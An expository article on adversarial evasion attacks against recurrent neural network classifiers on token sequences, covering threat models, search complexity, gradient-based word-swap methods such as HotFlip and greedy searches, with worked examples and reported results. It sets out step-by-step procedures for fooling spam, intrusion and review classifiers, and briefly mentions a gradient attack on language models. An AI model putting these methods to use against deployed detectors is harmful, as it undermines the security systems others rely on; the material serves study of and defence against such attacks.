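# Adversarial robustness of recurrent neural networks on discrete sequence inputs

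## Recurrent classifiers, discrete inputs and what counts as an attack

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next, so its output can depend on all earlier elements. Engineers have trained these models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, filter spam, predict an intruder's next move on a computer network, and estimate a patient's risk of heart disease from years of medical visits. In each of these tasks, the input is a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a finite vocabulary, such as words, logged actions or diagnosis codes.

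Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps its correct predictions when someone alters the input to change them. Early work dealt with spam filters and later with images. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) extended it to recurrent models in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained a review classifier that labelled all of its roughly 2,000 training reviews correctly, then replaced words in those reviews until it got every one wrong. This took about 9 replacements per review, in reviews that averaged about 71 words. The model was weak, with only 78% accuracy on reviews outside the training set, but the experiment showed that changing a few words could be enough to cause errors.

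Most of the evidence comes from the years when recurrent networks led the field, so the experimental figures describe models from that period. The chapter *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* dates the period from 2011 to the rise of Transformers, which began in 2017.

### From tokens to a prediction

A network computes with numbers, so each token must first become a vector. The simplest choice is a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 in the token's entry and 0 in all the others. Multiplying a learned matrix by this vector selects one column of the matrix, which is the token's embedding, written x_t for the token at step t. Papernot and colleagues gave each of 10,000 dictionary words an embedding of 128 numbers. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues,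 2020) used 70 numbers for each of 1,103 actions that an intruder might take.

The network then updates its hidden state by the rule

h_t = φ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

W and U are weight matrices and b is a bias vector, all learned in training and the same at every step. The sum inside the brackets is the pre-activation. The activation function φ acts on each coordinate of the pre-activation separately. It is usually the hyperbolic tangent tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, or the logistic sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose values lie between 0 and 1.

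After the last token, at step T, the classifier computes a score for each class y from the last hidden state,

s_y = w_y · h_T + c_y

where w_y is a weight vector and c_y a constant. A final function turns the scores into probabilities. Not every recurrent classifier has this readout. The review classifier of Papernot and colleagues averaged the hidden layer's outputs over all steps, which gives an early word a direct route to the output. With a readout from the last state alone, an early word can influence the prediction only through the chain of later states.

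Writing out three steps makes that chain visible:

h_3 = φ(W φ(W φ(W h_0 + U x_1 + b) + U x_2 + b) + U x_3 + b)

The first token passes through φ three times, and the last passes through it once. Because φ is nonlinear, the effect of changing x_1 depends on x_2 and x_3. Two changes with small separate effects may have a large combined effect, or the reverse. This is the main reason attacks on these models must search over combinations of changes rather than rank the tokens once.

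### The LSTM

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. The gradient, which tells the training procedure how to adjust the weights, tends to shrink towards zero or to blow up as it passes back through many steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory network of 1997, the LSTM, was one of the first successful remedies, and it is the model in most of the experiments on this topic. It adds a second vector, the cell state c_t, and three gates whose values lie between 0 and 1. In a common form the equations are:

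- input gate: i_t = σ(W_i h_{t−1} + U_i x_t + b_i)
- forget gate: f_t = σ(W_f h_{t−1} + U_f x_t + b_f)
- output gate: o_t = σ(W_o h_{t−1} + U_o x_t + b_o)
- candidate: g_t = tanh(W_g h_{t−1} + U_g x_t + b_g)
- cell state: c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t
- hidden state: h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The sign ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication. The candidate holds the new content from the current token. The input gate sets how much of that content enters the cell, and the forget gate sets how much of the old cell state remains. While the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the cell state does not change. The output gate sets how much of the cell state enters the hidden state, and only the hidden state is passed to the output layer. A cell can therefore gather information over many steps without visible effect and then, as *Dive into Deep Learning* points out, suddenly affect the rest of the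 network when the output gate opens.

Researchers have tried many variants of the LSTM. The original version had no forget gate, and some later ones add "peephole" connections that also feed the cell state to the gates. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, merges the input and forget gates into one. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared eight variants with the standard design on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 training runs, and found none significantly better. The forget gate and the tanh on the cell's output were the most critical parts.

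Each token fed to an LSTM affects the three gates and the candidate cell state. An attacker's substituted word can therefore do damage by adding misleading content or by driving the forget gate towards 0, which erases what the earlier words contributed.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

An evasion attack changes the input of a trained classifier without changing its weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, lists three classes of attack on predictive systems: evasion, poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and attacks on privacy. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and access, and knowledge of the learning process. A threat model specifies these for a particular case, and a claim about robustness means little without one.

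Suppose the attacker wants a wrong class y and has a budget of K token changes. The attack problem is then

maximise s_y(x′) over all sequences x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ K

where x is the original sequence and d counts the changes. A substitution puts another token in an existing position, a deletion removes a token, and an insertion adds one. The attack succeeds if the best x′ makes the classifier predict y, or, under a stricter rule, if the probability of y passes a threshold; Wang and colleagues required 0.5 in one set of runs and 0.7 in another. An attacker who does not mind which wrong class comes out can solve the problem for each of them and keep the best result. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, and the distinction disappears.

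Papers state the problem slightly differently. Papernot and colleagues looked for the smallest change that alters the prediction, where size can be measured, for example, by the number of changed steps. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, allowed only replacements and gave each position its own short list of candidates. Wang and colleagues represented the input as binary switches, one for every possible value at every position. An insertion turns a switch on, a deletion turns one off, and a substitution does both at the same position.

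This use of "insertion" can mislead readers who are thinking of text. Adding a diagnosis code to a medical record and inserting a word into a sentence each count as one change under the budget. But a visit can have several codes, so adding one leaves every other visit in place, whereas inserting a word shifts all later words by one step, and a recurrent network then processes each of them with a different hidden state.

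Lei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also use the same reformulation, and much of the theory depends on it. They define g(S) as the highest score of the wrong class that the attacker can produce using any selection of changes from a set S. The attacker then looks for the S with at most K members that has the highest g(S). Enlarging S can never lower g(S), because the attacker need not use every change in S.

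A threat model also specifies the attacker's access to the network. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Papernot and colleagues assumed white-box access and conceded that real attackers often lack it. Black-box methods already existed for other networks. In these, an attacker trains a substitute model on the target's outputs and crafts inputs that fool the substitute, many of which also fool the target. Adapting this approach to recurrent networks was still future work in 2016.

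### How large the search is, and what NP-hardness means

The intrusion data of Wang and colleagues give a realistic sense of scale. Each record has 20 steps, and each step holds one of 1,103 actions. An attacker with a budget of K = 3 substitutions chooses 3 of the 20 positions and an action for each of them:

C(20,3) × 1,103³ = 1,140 × 1,103³ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹²

(Excluding the action already in each position reduces 1,103 to 1,102 and hardly changes the total.) At a million predictions per second, trying every combination would take about eighteen days for one record. A fourth substitution raises the count to about 7 × 10¹⁵ and the time to more than two centuries. A single substitution gives only 20 × 1,102 = 22,040 possibilities, so a computer can try them all.

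Lei and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for classifiers in general. An algorithm that solved every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size) could also be used to solve many famous problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm. Their proof uses one of these, subset sum, which is the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to exactly a given target.

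The construction is short. Take a classifier that adds up the embeddings of its input and gives a higher score the closer the total lies to a target vector. Let position i hold a token whose embedding carries the i-th number, and let the only alternative at that position be a token whose embedding is zero. Replacing a token removes its number from the total. An attacker who could always find the best set of replacements would learn, from whether the best total hits the target, the answer to the subset-sum question. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign that this argument needs. With the sign in place the score is concave, not convex as the proposition states.)

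The theorem concerns the worst case over all classifiers, so it implies less about practice than it may seem to. The classifier in the proof adds embeddings and has no recurrence, and Lei and colleagues give no separate hardness proof for recurrent networks. The construction also lets the attacker replace any number of tokens, so the budget grows with the length of the sequence. For a fixed budget K, the number of candidates grows polynomially with sequence length and vocabulary size, so exhaustive search takes polynomial time, though it is often far too slow to run.

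The theorem concerns finding the best attack, but an attacker needs only one that works, so hardness does not make a given input safe. Wang and colleagues, who also describe the problem as NP-hard, ran a full greedy search, which tries every remaining single change in each round and keeps the best. Against their standard LSTM, it succeeded on every record in both the intrusion data and a set of medical records, with an average of 1.00 changes. When one change is enough, the first round will find it, so the search does not need to consider the trillion combinations at K = 3. The search was still slow, and the experimenters gave it up to an hour, compared with one minute for the faster methods.

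A greedy search that finds no attack within the budget does not prove that none exists, because a successful attack may combine changes that look useless individually. Ruling out an attack requires either a complete enumeration or a mathematical proof about the network.

### Why "small" does not mean a small numerical step

Attacks on image classifiers typically change each pixel's value by an amount too small for a person to see, and the result is still an image. Attackers can find such a change by taking a short step along the gradient.

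An attacker cannot change a token by an arbitrarily small amount. The vocabulary of Papernot and colleagues corresponds to 10,000 points in a 128-dimensional space, and almost all of that space is empty. An embedding that moves slightly off its point usually matches no token, so the attacker cannot put it in a review or a log file. The attacker has to replace one token with another, which may be a large change in the embedding even when the meaning changes little, because, as Lei and colleagues note, the embeddings of synonyms can lie far apart. Wang and colleagues add that a gradient describes the score well only close to the original embedding, so replacing even one word may move the input too far for the gradient to predict the new score.

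"Small" therefore needs another meaning, and one option is few changes, which is what the budget K measures. The number of changes is easy to count and applies to any vocabulary, but in text it is a poor guide to what a reader would notice. One attack by Papernot and colleagues changed the classifier's output for "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" by replacing "I" with "Excellent", a change any human reader would recognize as wrong.

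Under the other definition, an attack must preserve the text's meaning, which requires more checks. Lei and colleagues drew up to 15 candidate replacements for each word or sentence from paraphrase data and discarded those whose embeddings were too far from the original's. For news articles and Yelp business reviews, they also required that a language model find the altered text about as probable as the original. They dropped this test for emails, which contained too many corrupted words for the language model to be useful. They allowed up to 20% of the words to be replaced, so an attack that preserves meaning can change many more words than one that swaps a single damaging word.

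To check the result, Lei and colleagues showed five people sixty texts each, half of them altered. The readers' majority vote was as accurate on altered texts as on the originals for emails (80%) and reviews (100%). When they had to tell fake news articles from real ones, accuracy fell from 70% on the originals to 50% on the altered versions. Lei and colleagues took the overall result as a sign that the changes preserved the texts' meaning. The sample of news articles is too small to tell whether the drop was real or due to chance.

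Outside text, the corresponding requirement is that the altered input still works. A changed malicious program, for example, must still run. Wang and colleagues left this requirement out, arguing that such rules depend on the field and only shorten the list of permitted changes. Adding such rules would not change the form of the optimisation problem, but a success rate measured without them may overstate what a real attacker can do.

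### A three-token example

A network with a single hidden unit is small enough to follow by hand. Let the vocabulary consist of three tokens with one-dimensional embeddings, a = 1.0, b = 0.2 and c = −1.2, and let the update be

h_t = tanh(0.8 h_{t−1} + x_t), with h_0 = 0

In terms of the general rule, W is 0.8, U is 1 and the bias is zero. The classifier predicts the positive class if the last state is above 0. For the input "a b a" the states are:

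- h_1 = tanh(0.8 × 0 + 1.0) = tanh(1.000) ≈ 0.762
- h_2 = tanh(0.8 × 0.762 + 0.2) = tanh(0.809) ≈ 0.669
- h_3 = tanh(0.8 × 0.669 + 1.0) = tanh(1.535) ≈ 0.911

The prediction is positive. With a budget of one substitution, the attacker has six options, two alternatives at each of three positions. Only replacing the last token with c makes the prediction negative, giving h_3 = tanh(0.535 − 1.2) ≈ −0.581. If the threat model allows insertions, appending c also makes it negative, with a last state of about −0.439.

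In the same example, the attacker has to change the embedding more when limited to actual tokens. If the attacker could set the last embedding freely, any value below about −0.535 would work, a move of little more than 1.5 from the original 1.0. The nearest token that works is c, at −1.2, which requires a move of 2.2.

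## Turning gradients into token changes

With six options, an attacker can run the network on each one. The intrusion records described earlier allow 22,040 single substitutions, but a white-box attacker can avoid most of those runs by using the gradient. One backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every input embedding, which the attacker can use to estimate the effect of every possible substitution. Swapping a token often changes its embedding too much for these estimates to be accurate, and gradient-based attacks differ mainly in how they handle this.

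### The gradient for an early token

Write a_t for the pre-activation at step t, so that h_t = φ(a_t). A small change in x_t changes a_t by U times that amount. Each hidden unit then multiplies its part of the change by the derivative φ′ at its own pre-activation. If D_t is the diagonal matrix that holds these derivatives, the chain rule gives

∂h_t/∂x_t = D_t U and ∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} = D_t W

On the way from an early token to the score s_y, each later state contributes a factor:

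∂s_y/∂x_t = w_yᵀ (D_T W)(D_{T−1} W) ⋯ (D_{t+1} W) D_t U

For the last token, the product is w_yᵀ D_T U. A token ten steps earlier has ten more factors of the form D W, so the gradient can shrink or grow roughly exponentially with a token's distance from the end. The derivative of tanh is 1 − h², which is at most 1, and the derivative of the sigmoid is at most 1/4. Both derivatives approach zero when a unit saturates.

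Backpropagation computes these products for all positions together. It starts from δ_T = D_T w_y, works backwards with δ_t = D_t Wᵀ δ_{t+1}, and obtains the gradient for token t as Uᵀ δ_t. Training uses the same procedure to find gradients with respect to the weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input.

An LSTM has more routes from an early token to the output. One runs along the cell state, where each step multiplies the signal by the forget gate, so a gradient can survive many steps if the forget gates stay close to 1.

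In the three-token example, where W is 0.8, the derivatives 1 − h² at the three steps of "a b a" are 0.420, 0.552 and 0.169. The gradients of the last state are therefore:

- position 3: 0.169
- position 2: 0.169 × 0.8 × 0.552 ≈ 0.075
- position 1: 0.075 × 0.8 × 0.420 ≈ 0.025

By this measure the last token has almost seven times as much influence as the first, although both are the same token.

### Choosing a word by the signs of its gradient

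Papernot and colleagues unrolled the recurrent network over its time steps to remove the loop, then computed its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a review classifier with 128-number embeddings, each entry is a vector of 128 derivatives. They differentiated the scores that enter the final softmax, which turns them into probabilities, because the gradients of the scores are more stable than those of the probabilities. With only two classes, lowering the probability of one raises that of the other, so the attack needs only the derivatives for the predicted class.

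The next step was to turn a direction into a word. The fast gradient sign method, an attack developed for images, shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. Papernot and colleagues kept the signs and looked for a dictionary word to match them:

1. Run the classifier on the review and note the predicted class.
2. Select a word in the review. The algorithm has no rule for which one.
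3. Take the signs of the 128 derivatives of the predicted class's score at that word.
4. For each of the 10,000 dictionary words, subtract its embedding from the current word's embedding and take the signs of the result. Choose the dictionary word whose signs agree best with those from step 3. In most coordinates, this word lies in the direction that lowers the score.
5. Make the replacement, run the classifier again and continue with another word until the prediction changes.

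As printed, the algorithm uses the Jacobian of the original review throughout, so later replacements rely on gradients that earlier ones have made out of date.

This procedure replaced an average of 9.18 words per review, or about 13% of the text, when used against the LSTM review classifier described earlier. Papernot and colleagues report no attack on test reviews, so the figure applies only to reviews the model was trained on. They also did not require the altered reviews to stay grammatical or keep their meaning, and left those constraints to future work.

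The sign rule discards useful information about magnitude. In the three-token example, the attacker wants to lower the last state by replacing the final a. Both b and c lie below a, so their differences from a have the same sign and the rule ranks them equally, although only c changes the prediction. Exact ties are less likely with 128 coordinates, but a derivative near zero still counts as much as the largest one.

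In *Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks*, a Stanford student project, Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon tried a variant on unseen film reviews. They selected the word whose embedding reached furthest in the desired direction and changed the most recent words first because an LSTM's memory is limited. With at most 35 replacements in reviews cut to 250 words, accuracy fell from 82.24% on the full test set to 39.86% on the 291 reviews they attacked. A simpler attack, which replaced five words using statistics from a separate Naive Bayes classifier, reduced it to 59.36%. The gradient attack could change seven times as many words, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage came from the gradient. The altered text was often gibberish. For example, "This excellent movie made me cry!" became "This excellent tsunga telsim grrr cry".

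### HotFlip: a score for every swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, replaced the sign match with a direct estimate of how much a swap raises the classifier's loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. They differentiated the loss J with respect to the one-hot vectors. Changing token a to token b at position t lowers entry a of the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in loss is

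∂J/∂(entry b at t) − ∂J/∂(entry a at t)

Because a one-hot vector simply selects an embedding, the same score has a second form. If e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to x_t, the score equals

(e_b − e_a) · g_t

This score is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. It uses the size of each derivative and the length of the step as well as their signs, and it can compare changes at different positions. One forward and one backward pass provide the gradients for scoring every substitution. The attacker must still calculate a dot product for each substitution, but that takes much less computation than a forward pass.

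To make several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues applied one swap, recomputed the gradient and used it to score the next swap. A beam search, which keeps the b best partial attacks at each step, needs on the order of b × r forward and backward passes for r changes. Running the model on every possible swap instead multiplies the number of forward passes by the sequence length and the vocabulary size. Ebrahimi and colleagues treated inserting or deleting a character as a series of swaps, since every later character in the word moves by one place, and divided the score by a factor that grows with the number of swaps.

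The main target model read characters, so each token was a letter or symbol. Convolutional layers combined the characters of each word into a vector, and a two-layer LSTM read the word vectors and assigned news articles to one of four topics. Changing one letter in "mood" moved an article from World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%. On the full test set, an attack using only substitutions succeeded 98.16% of the time. In a separate run on a tenth of the test set, which also allowed insertions and deletions, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters to reach a wrong prediction at 50% confidence. The edits reduced human readers' median accuracy only slightly, from 87.49% to 85.71%.

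Attacks were much harder to carry out by changing words than by changing characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement word to have the same part of speech and a similar embedding, and they excluded very common function words. Under these rules, only 41 attacks with one or two word changes succeeded against a convolutional classifier of film reviews, about 2% of the correctly classified test sentences. The high success rate of character changes therefore depended partly on how many harmless-looking edits a word's spelling allows.

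A similar score with a looser rule for replacements worked better on words. In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) changed up to a quarter of a text, using only replacements close to the original word in an embedding space adjusted to separate antonyms from synonyms. One backward pass gave the scores for each step, whereas earlier synonym attacks ran the classifier once per candidate. The researchers tested the attack on 200 texts sampled from each of three datasets, with LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs among the targets, and report that it was about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier attack. It reduced accuracy about as much as most of its competitors, but a slower genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of altered texts, always reduced it most.

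### Where the estimate goes wrong

The three-token network is small enough to compare the first-order estimate with the truth for all six substitutions.

| Change to "a b a" | Estimated last state | Actual last state |
|---|---|---|
| position 3 to c | 0.54 | −0.58 |
| position 3 to b | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| position 2 to c | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| position 1 to c | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| position 1 to b | 0.89 | 0.86 |
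| position 2 to a | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The estimate for changing position 3 to c is 0.911 + (−2.2) × 0.169 ≈ 0.54, but the actual value is −0.58, which changes the prediction. An attacker who trusted the estimate would wrongly conclude that no single substitution works. The estimate uses the slope at the original pre-activation, 1.535, where tanh is fairly flat. The substitution moves the pre-activation to −0.665, through the steep region around zero. The average slope along that path is about 0.68, four times the slope at the start.

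The same estimate still ranks the right change first, so an attacker who tested only that candidate would find the successful attack in one run. The order below it is wrong. Changing position 3 to b ranks second by the estimate but fourth in reality. The estimate ranks this short step, at a position with a large gradient, above longer steps at earlier positions, where the slope rises sharply along the way.

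These errors depend on curvature. If β is an upper bound on the size of the score's curvature along a step of length ‖δ‖, the estimate is wrong by at most

β ‖δ‖² / 2

The error can therefore grow with the square of the step. Changing position 3 to c takes a step 2.75 times as long as changing it to b, and the error is about 7.5 times as large (1.12 against 0.15), close to 2.75². The curvature of tanh never exceeds about 0.77, so the error for c is at most 1.86, but this bound is too loose to determine whether the prediction will change.

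The bound also implies that if the estimated scores of two changes differ by more than the sum of their error bounds, the estimated order is correct. This condition is easiest to meet when the steps are short and the gap between the scores is large.

### Replacing a one-hot vector with probabilities

HotFlip computes the gradient once, at the original token, and then switches directly to a new token. An attacker can instead change the input gradually by replacing the one-hot vector at a position with a probability vector p, which can give some weight to every token. The network then receives the weighted average of the embeddings, the sum of p_v e_v over all tokens v. Its output is a smooth function of p, so gradient ascent can change p in small steps and recompute the gradient each time.

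In the example, let the last position hold c with weight q and a with weight 1 − q. Its embedding is then 1 − 2.2q, and the prediction changes once q exceeds about 0.70. The slope becomes steeper as q increases, which a gradual search would account for but the single estimate at q = 0 does not.

A weighted average of embeddings is not a token, so the attacker must eventually choose a real one. Suppose the weights on a, b and c are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The average embedding is −0.48, which leaves the last state at about 0.06 and the prediction positive. Choosing c, the most probable token, changes the last state to −0.58 and makes the prediction negative. Choosing a single token helps the attacker here, but it can also undo an attack that worked with the average.

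The Gumbel-softmax, also called the Concrete distribution, makes the network see inputs that are closer to real tokens while p is still being optimised. It draws a random vector with entries

C_v = exp((log p_v + ε_v)/τ) / Σ_u exp((log p_u + ε_u)/τ)

where ε_v = −log(−log u_v) and u_v is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise makes different tokens win in different draws, and the token with the largest entry follows the probabilities in p exactly. The temperature τ controls how close each draw is to a one-hot vector. Since the noise does not depend on p, the attacker can differentiate C with respect to p and use ordinary gradient methods.

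If the three noise values in the example are equal, they cancel, which isolates the effect of the temperature. With τ = 0.5, the formula squares the probabilities and rescales them, so weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 become about 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82. The average embedding is now −0.87 and the last state is −0.33, which has the same sign as with the real token c. A lower temperature brings the mixture even closer to c but makes the gradients more erratic.

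### Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces two methods that first choose which positions to change, then choose the replacements. The simpler one, Greedy Attack, uses no gradients and is a useful comparison. It masks each token in turn with a padding symbol, runs the classifier, and selects the k positions where masking most raises the chance of a wrong prediction. It then tries every candidate replacement at each selected position and keeps the best.

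For a text of 108 words with 500 candidates per position and k = 5, this takes about 2,600 runs of the classifier, compared with about 270,000 for a full greedy search. However, because the method masks one token at a time, it can miss positions that matter only in combination. In the three-token example, masking ranks position 3 first, and trying b and c there finds the successful change.

Gumbel Attack does its optimisation in advance by training one network to assign probabilities to positions and another to assign probabilities to replacement words. During training, Gumbel-softmax draws from these probabilities produce mixed embeddings, the target classifier processes them, and gradients flow back through the classifier to both networks. Once trained, the networks select the changes for a new text without running the target. The attacker must fix the number of changes before training.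 Other methods, such as the probabilistic categorical attack, optimise the probabilities separately for each input.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on a bidirectional LSTM that sorted questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics with 70.84% accuracy. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. Greedy Attack had the highest success rate. Gumbel Attack was the fastest, even counting its training time, but on the LSTM it did worse than an older combination that selected the positions with the largest gradients and applied Papernot's sign rule there. They rated the sign rule's success as low at randomly selected positions, which suggests that the choice of position had been one of its main weaknesses.

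In this comparison, Greedy Attack chose replacements from words with nearby embeddings, while Gumbel Attack chose from the 500 most frequent words. The word lists alone do not explain the result, because Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) found the same ranking on the LSTM in the preprint when they gave every method the same 500 words. Nearby embeddings also did not guarantee a similar meaning. One successful attack replaced "bored" with "diet", which changed a question's predicted category from Family and Relationships to Health.

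Exact evaluation can reduce the number of words an attack has to change. In a related test on film reviews, Greedy Attack changed an average of 2.12 words to alter a convolutional classifier's prediction, while the combination of large gradients and the sign rule changed 9.20.

### When first-order scores are good enough

An attacker can use gradients to choose positions, replacement words or both, and the evidence differs for each use. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, tested the choice of position on its own. They ranked the words in a text by gradient norm, then used exact evaluation to find the best substitute for each word in that order. They ran the comparison against an LSTM on two review datasets, with three sources of substitute words.

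In five of the six cases, the gradient order succeeded only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points more often than a random order. In the sixth, which used short film reviews and substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings, the gradient order succeeded on 76.6% of texts and the random order on 68.0%. Ordering words by the effect of deleting them reached 80.2%, and a full greedy search reached 87.6%. The greedy search needed an average of 187 queries per successful attack, compared with 36 for the gradient order.

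These results are not direct evidence against HotFlip, which uses a different score from gradient length. Gradient length measures how fast the output changes in the steepest direction, but there may be no permitted word in that direction. HotFlip's score uses the actual difference between two embeddings. The order of replacement also mattered less in the test by Yoo and colleagues than it would under a tight budget, because the attack could continue until it had replaced every word that had a substitute.

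First-order scores are most reliable for comparing short steps, such as swaps between words with nearby embeddings. Candidates at the same position are also easier to compare than candidates at different positions, because they share one gradient and the same later tokens. In the three-token network, the estimate ranks the alternatives correctly at each position because raising any embedding always raises the last state. This ranking is not guaranteed to be correct in a larger network. The scores become unreliable when a swap moves a unit out of a flat region or when an attacker adds up the scores of several changes without recomputing the gradient.

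For these reasons, an attacker can use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and then run the model to choose among them. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack on language models that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. As *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes it, the attack uses first-order scores to select promising replacements at each position, samples from them, and runs forward passes to determine which one to keep. That paper's own method predicts the gradient instead of computing it with a backward pass, but keeps the exact evaluation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) includes an experiment that omits this evaluation and uses HotFlip's score directly to pick word swaps in a model's written reasoning. The swaps are meant to make the text less useful for training a copy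 of the model.

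## Searching for the best combination of changes

An attacker limited to one change needs only the best single change, but an attacker allowed several must choose a set. Ranking changes by their individual effects can produce the wrong set, even when each effect is measured exactly.

### A ranking that picks the wrong pair

We can see the problem in the three-token network if the attacker has a short list of permitted replacements at each position, as in many text attacks. Let the input again be "a b a", which gives a last state of 0.91. The attacker may change up to two tokens. The only permitted replacement is c at positions 1 and 2, and b at position 3.

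| Changes | Last state |
|---|---|
| position 2 to c | 0.52 |
| position 1 to c | 0.57 |
| position 3 to b | 0.63 |
| positions 1 and 2 | 0.23 |
| positions 1 and 3 | −0.15 |
| positions 2 and 3 | −0.22 |

No single change makes the prediction negative. An attacker who ranks the three changes once and makes the top two will change positions 1 and 2, and the prediction will stay positive. Both successful pairs include position 3, the weakest change on its own because it falls on the flat part of tanh. Once a c at position 2 has lowered the last pre-activation from 1.535 to 0.58, the change at position 3 falls on the steep part and has a larger effect.

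A greedy search rescores the remaining changes after each choice. Here it picks position 2, finds that position 3 now helps more than position 1, and succeeds.

### Plain greedy search

Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, used greedy search to replace words with near-synonyms. Each round works as follows:

1. For every word in the text, list its 15 nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to bring synonyms together.
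2. Discard replacements that break the constraints on meaning and fluency.
3. Run the classifier on each remaining one-word change and keep the change that most raises the score of the wrong class.
4. Stop when that score reaches 0.7 or half the words have changed.

For a text of n words with k candidates per word, a round takes up to n × k runs of the classifier. Ten changes to a 100-word text with 15 candidates per word therefore take about 15,000 runs.

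The meaning constraint limits how far the average of the text's word vectors may move. The fluency constraint allows the text's probability under a language model to change by a factor of at most e² (about 7.4) in either direction. Kuleshov and colleagues dropped the fluency constraint for spam, as Lei and colleagues did later.

The LSTM had 512 hidden units and averaged its outputs over all steps. The attack reduced its accuracy from 99.1% to 39.8% on spam, from 95.3% to 24.0% on Yelp reviews and from 93.0% to 37.0% on fake news. A control attack chose randomly from the permitted replacements instead of taking the best. Accuracy then stayed at 94.5% or higher on all three tasks, so the large drops came from the search, and swapping in near-synonyms had little effect by itself.

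Short candidate lists also save time. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) compares two attacks on an LSTM, a constrained greedy search and the method of Papernot and colleagues. It reports that the greedy search produces better text and runs much faster, because it considers a limited set of substitutes at each step instead of the whole vocabulary.

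### Gradient-guided greedy search

Plain greedy search tests every word in every round, although most words matter little, and it makes only one change at a time. Lei and colleagues addressed both problems by choosing positions with the gradient and replacements by exact evaluation. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the wrong class's score with respect to each word's embedding, and take the length of that gradient.
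2. Select the N positions with the longest gradients. Lei and colleagues set N to 5.
3. Build every text that combines the permitted replacements at those positions, including the option of leaving a position unchanged.
4. Run the classifier on all these texts and keep the one with the highest score.

The rounds continue until the score passes 0.7 or the number of changed words reaches its limit. Because the search tests replacements together, it can find a pair that works only in combination, as long as both positions are among the five.

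Step 2 borrows from coordinate descent, a method for continuous problems that updates one variable at a time. Coordinate descent provably converges faster when it updates the variable with the largest gradient than when it updates a random one. This result motivates step 2, but the guarantee doesn't extend to whole-word replacements.

With k candidates at each of N positions, a round needs (k + 1)^N runs. For N = 5 and the full list of 15 candidates, that is 16⁵, or about a million runs. A round of plain greedy search on a 100-word text needs 1,500. Yet Lei and colleagues measured shorter running times than for plain greedy search, so either the filters left far fewer than 15 candidates per word or the program did not build every combination. With two candidates per word, a round takes 3⁵ = 243 runs and can change five words, while plain greedy search takes 200 runs to change one.

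The full attack paraphrases whole sentences before it replaces words. A translation-based model generates paraphrases, and a plain greedy search chooses among them by running the classifier. Lei and colleagues did not use gradients at this stage because a paraphrase can change the number of words, after which the old gradients no longer match the word positions. They allowed the attack to paraphrase up to 20% of the sentences in news articles and reviews, and up to 60% in emails, and then to replace up to 20% of the words.

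The table gives their LSTM's accuracy before and after this attack. For comparison, it includes their own run of Kuleshov and colleagues' greedy attack, which used the same word lists and no sentence paraphrases but could replace up to half the words.

| Task | Before attack | Paraphrases, then up to 20% of words | Plain greedy, up to 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 93.3% | 16.5% | 22.8% |
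| Spam | 99.7% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 96.4% | 30.0% | 29.2% |

Lei and colleagues concluded that their attack flips more predictions with fewer word changes. On Yelp, it changed fewer words but did not flip more predictions, and the 24.0% that Kuleshov and colleagues had reported for their own LSTM was lower still.

Much of the effect came from the sentence paraphrases. Replacing 10% of the words without paraphrasing fooled the LSTM on only about 5% of Yelp reviews. When the attack could first paraphrase 60% of the sentences, the success rate rose to almost 60%. The accuracies in the table are therefore weak evidence of how well the gradient-guided word search works by itself.

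Lei and colleagues compared word searches without paraphrases on a convolutional classifier, not on the LSTM. When the searches could change at most 20% of the words, the gradient-guided search succeeded on 45.4% of news articles, 45.3% of emails and 55.9% of reviews. Plain greedy search succeeded on 28.4%, 24.9% and 45.0%, and took about four times as long.

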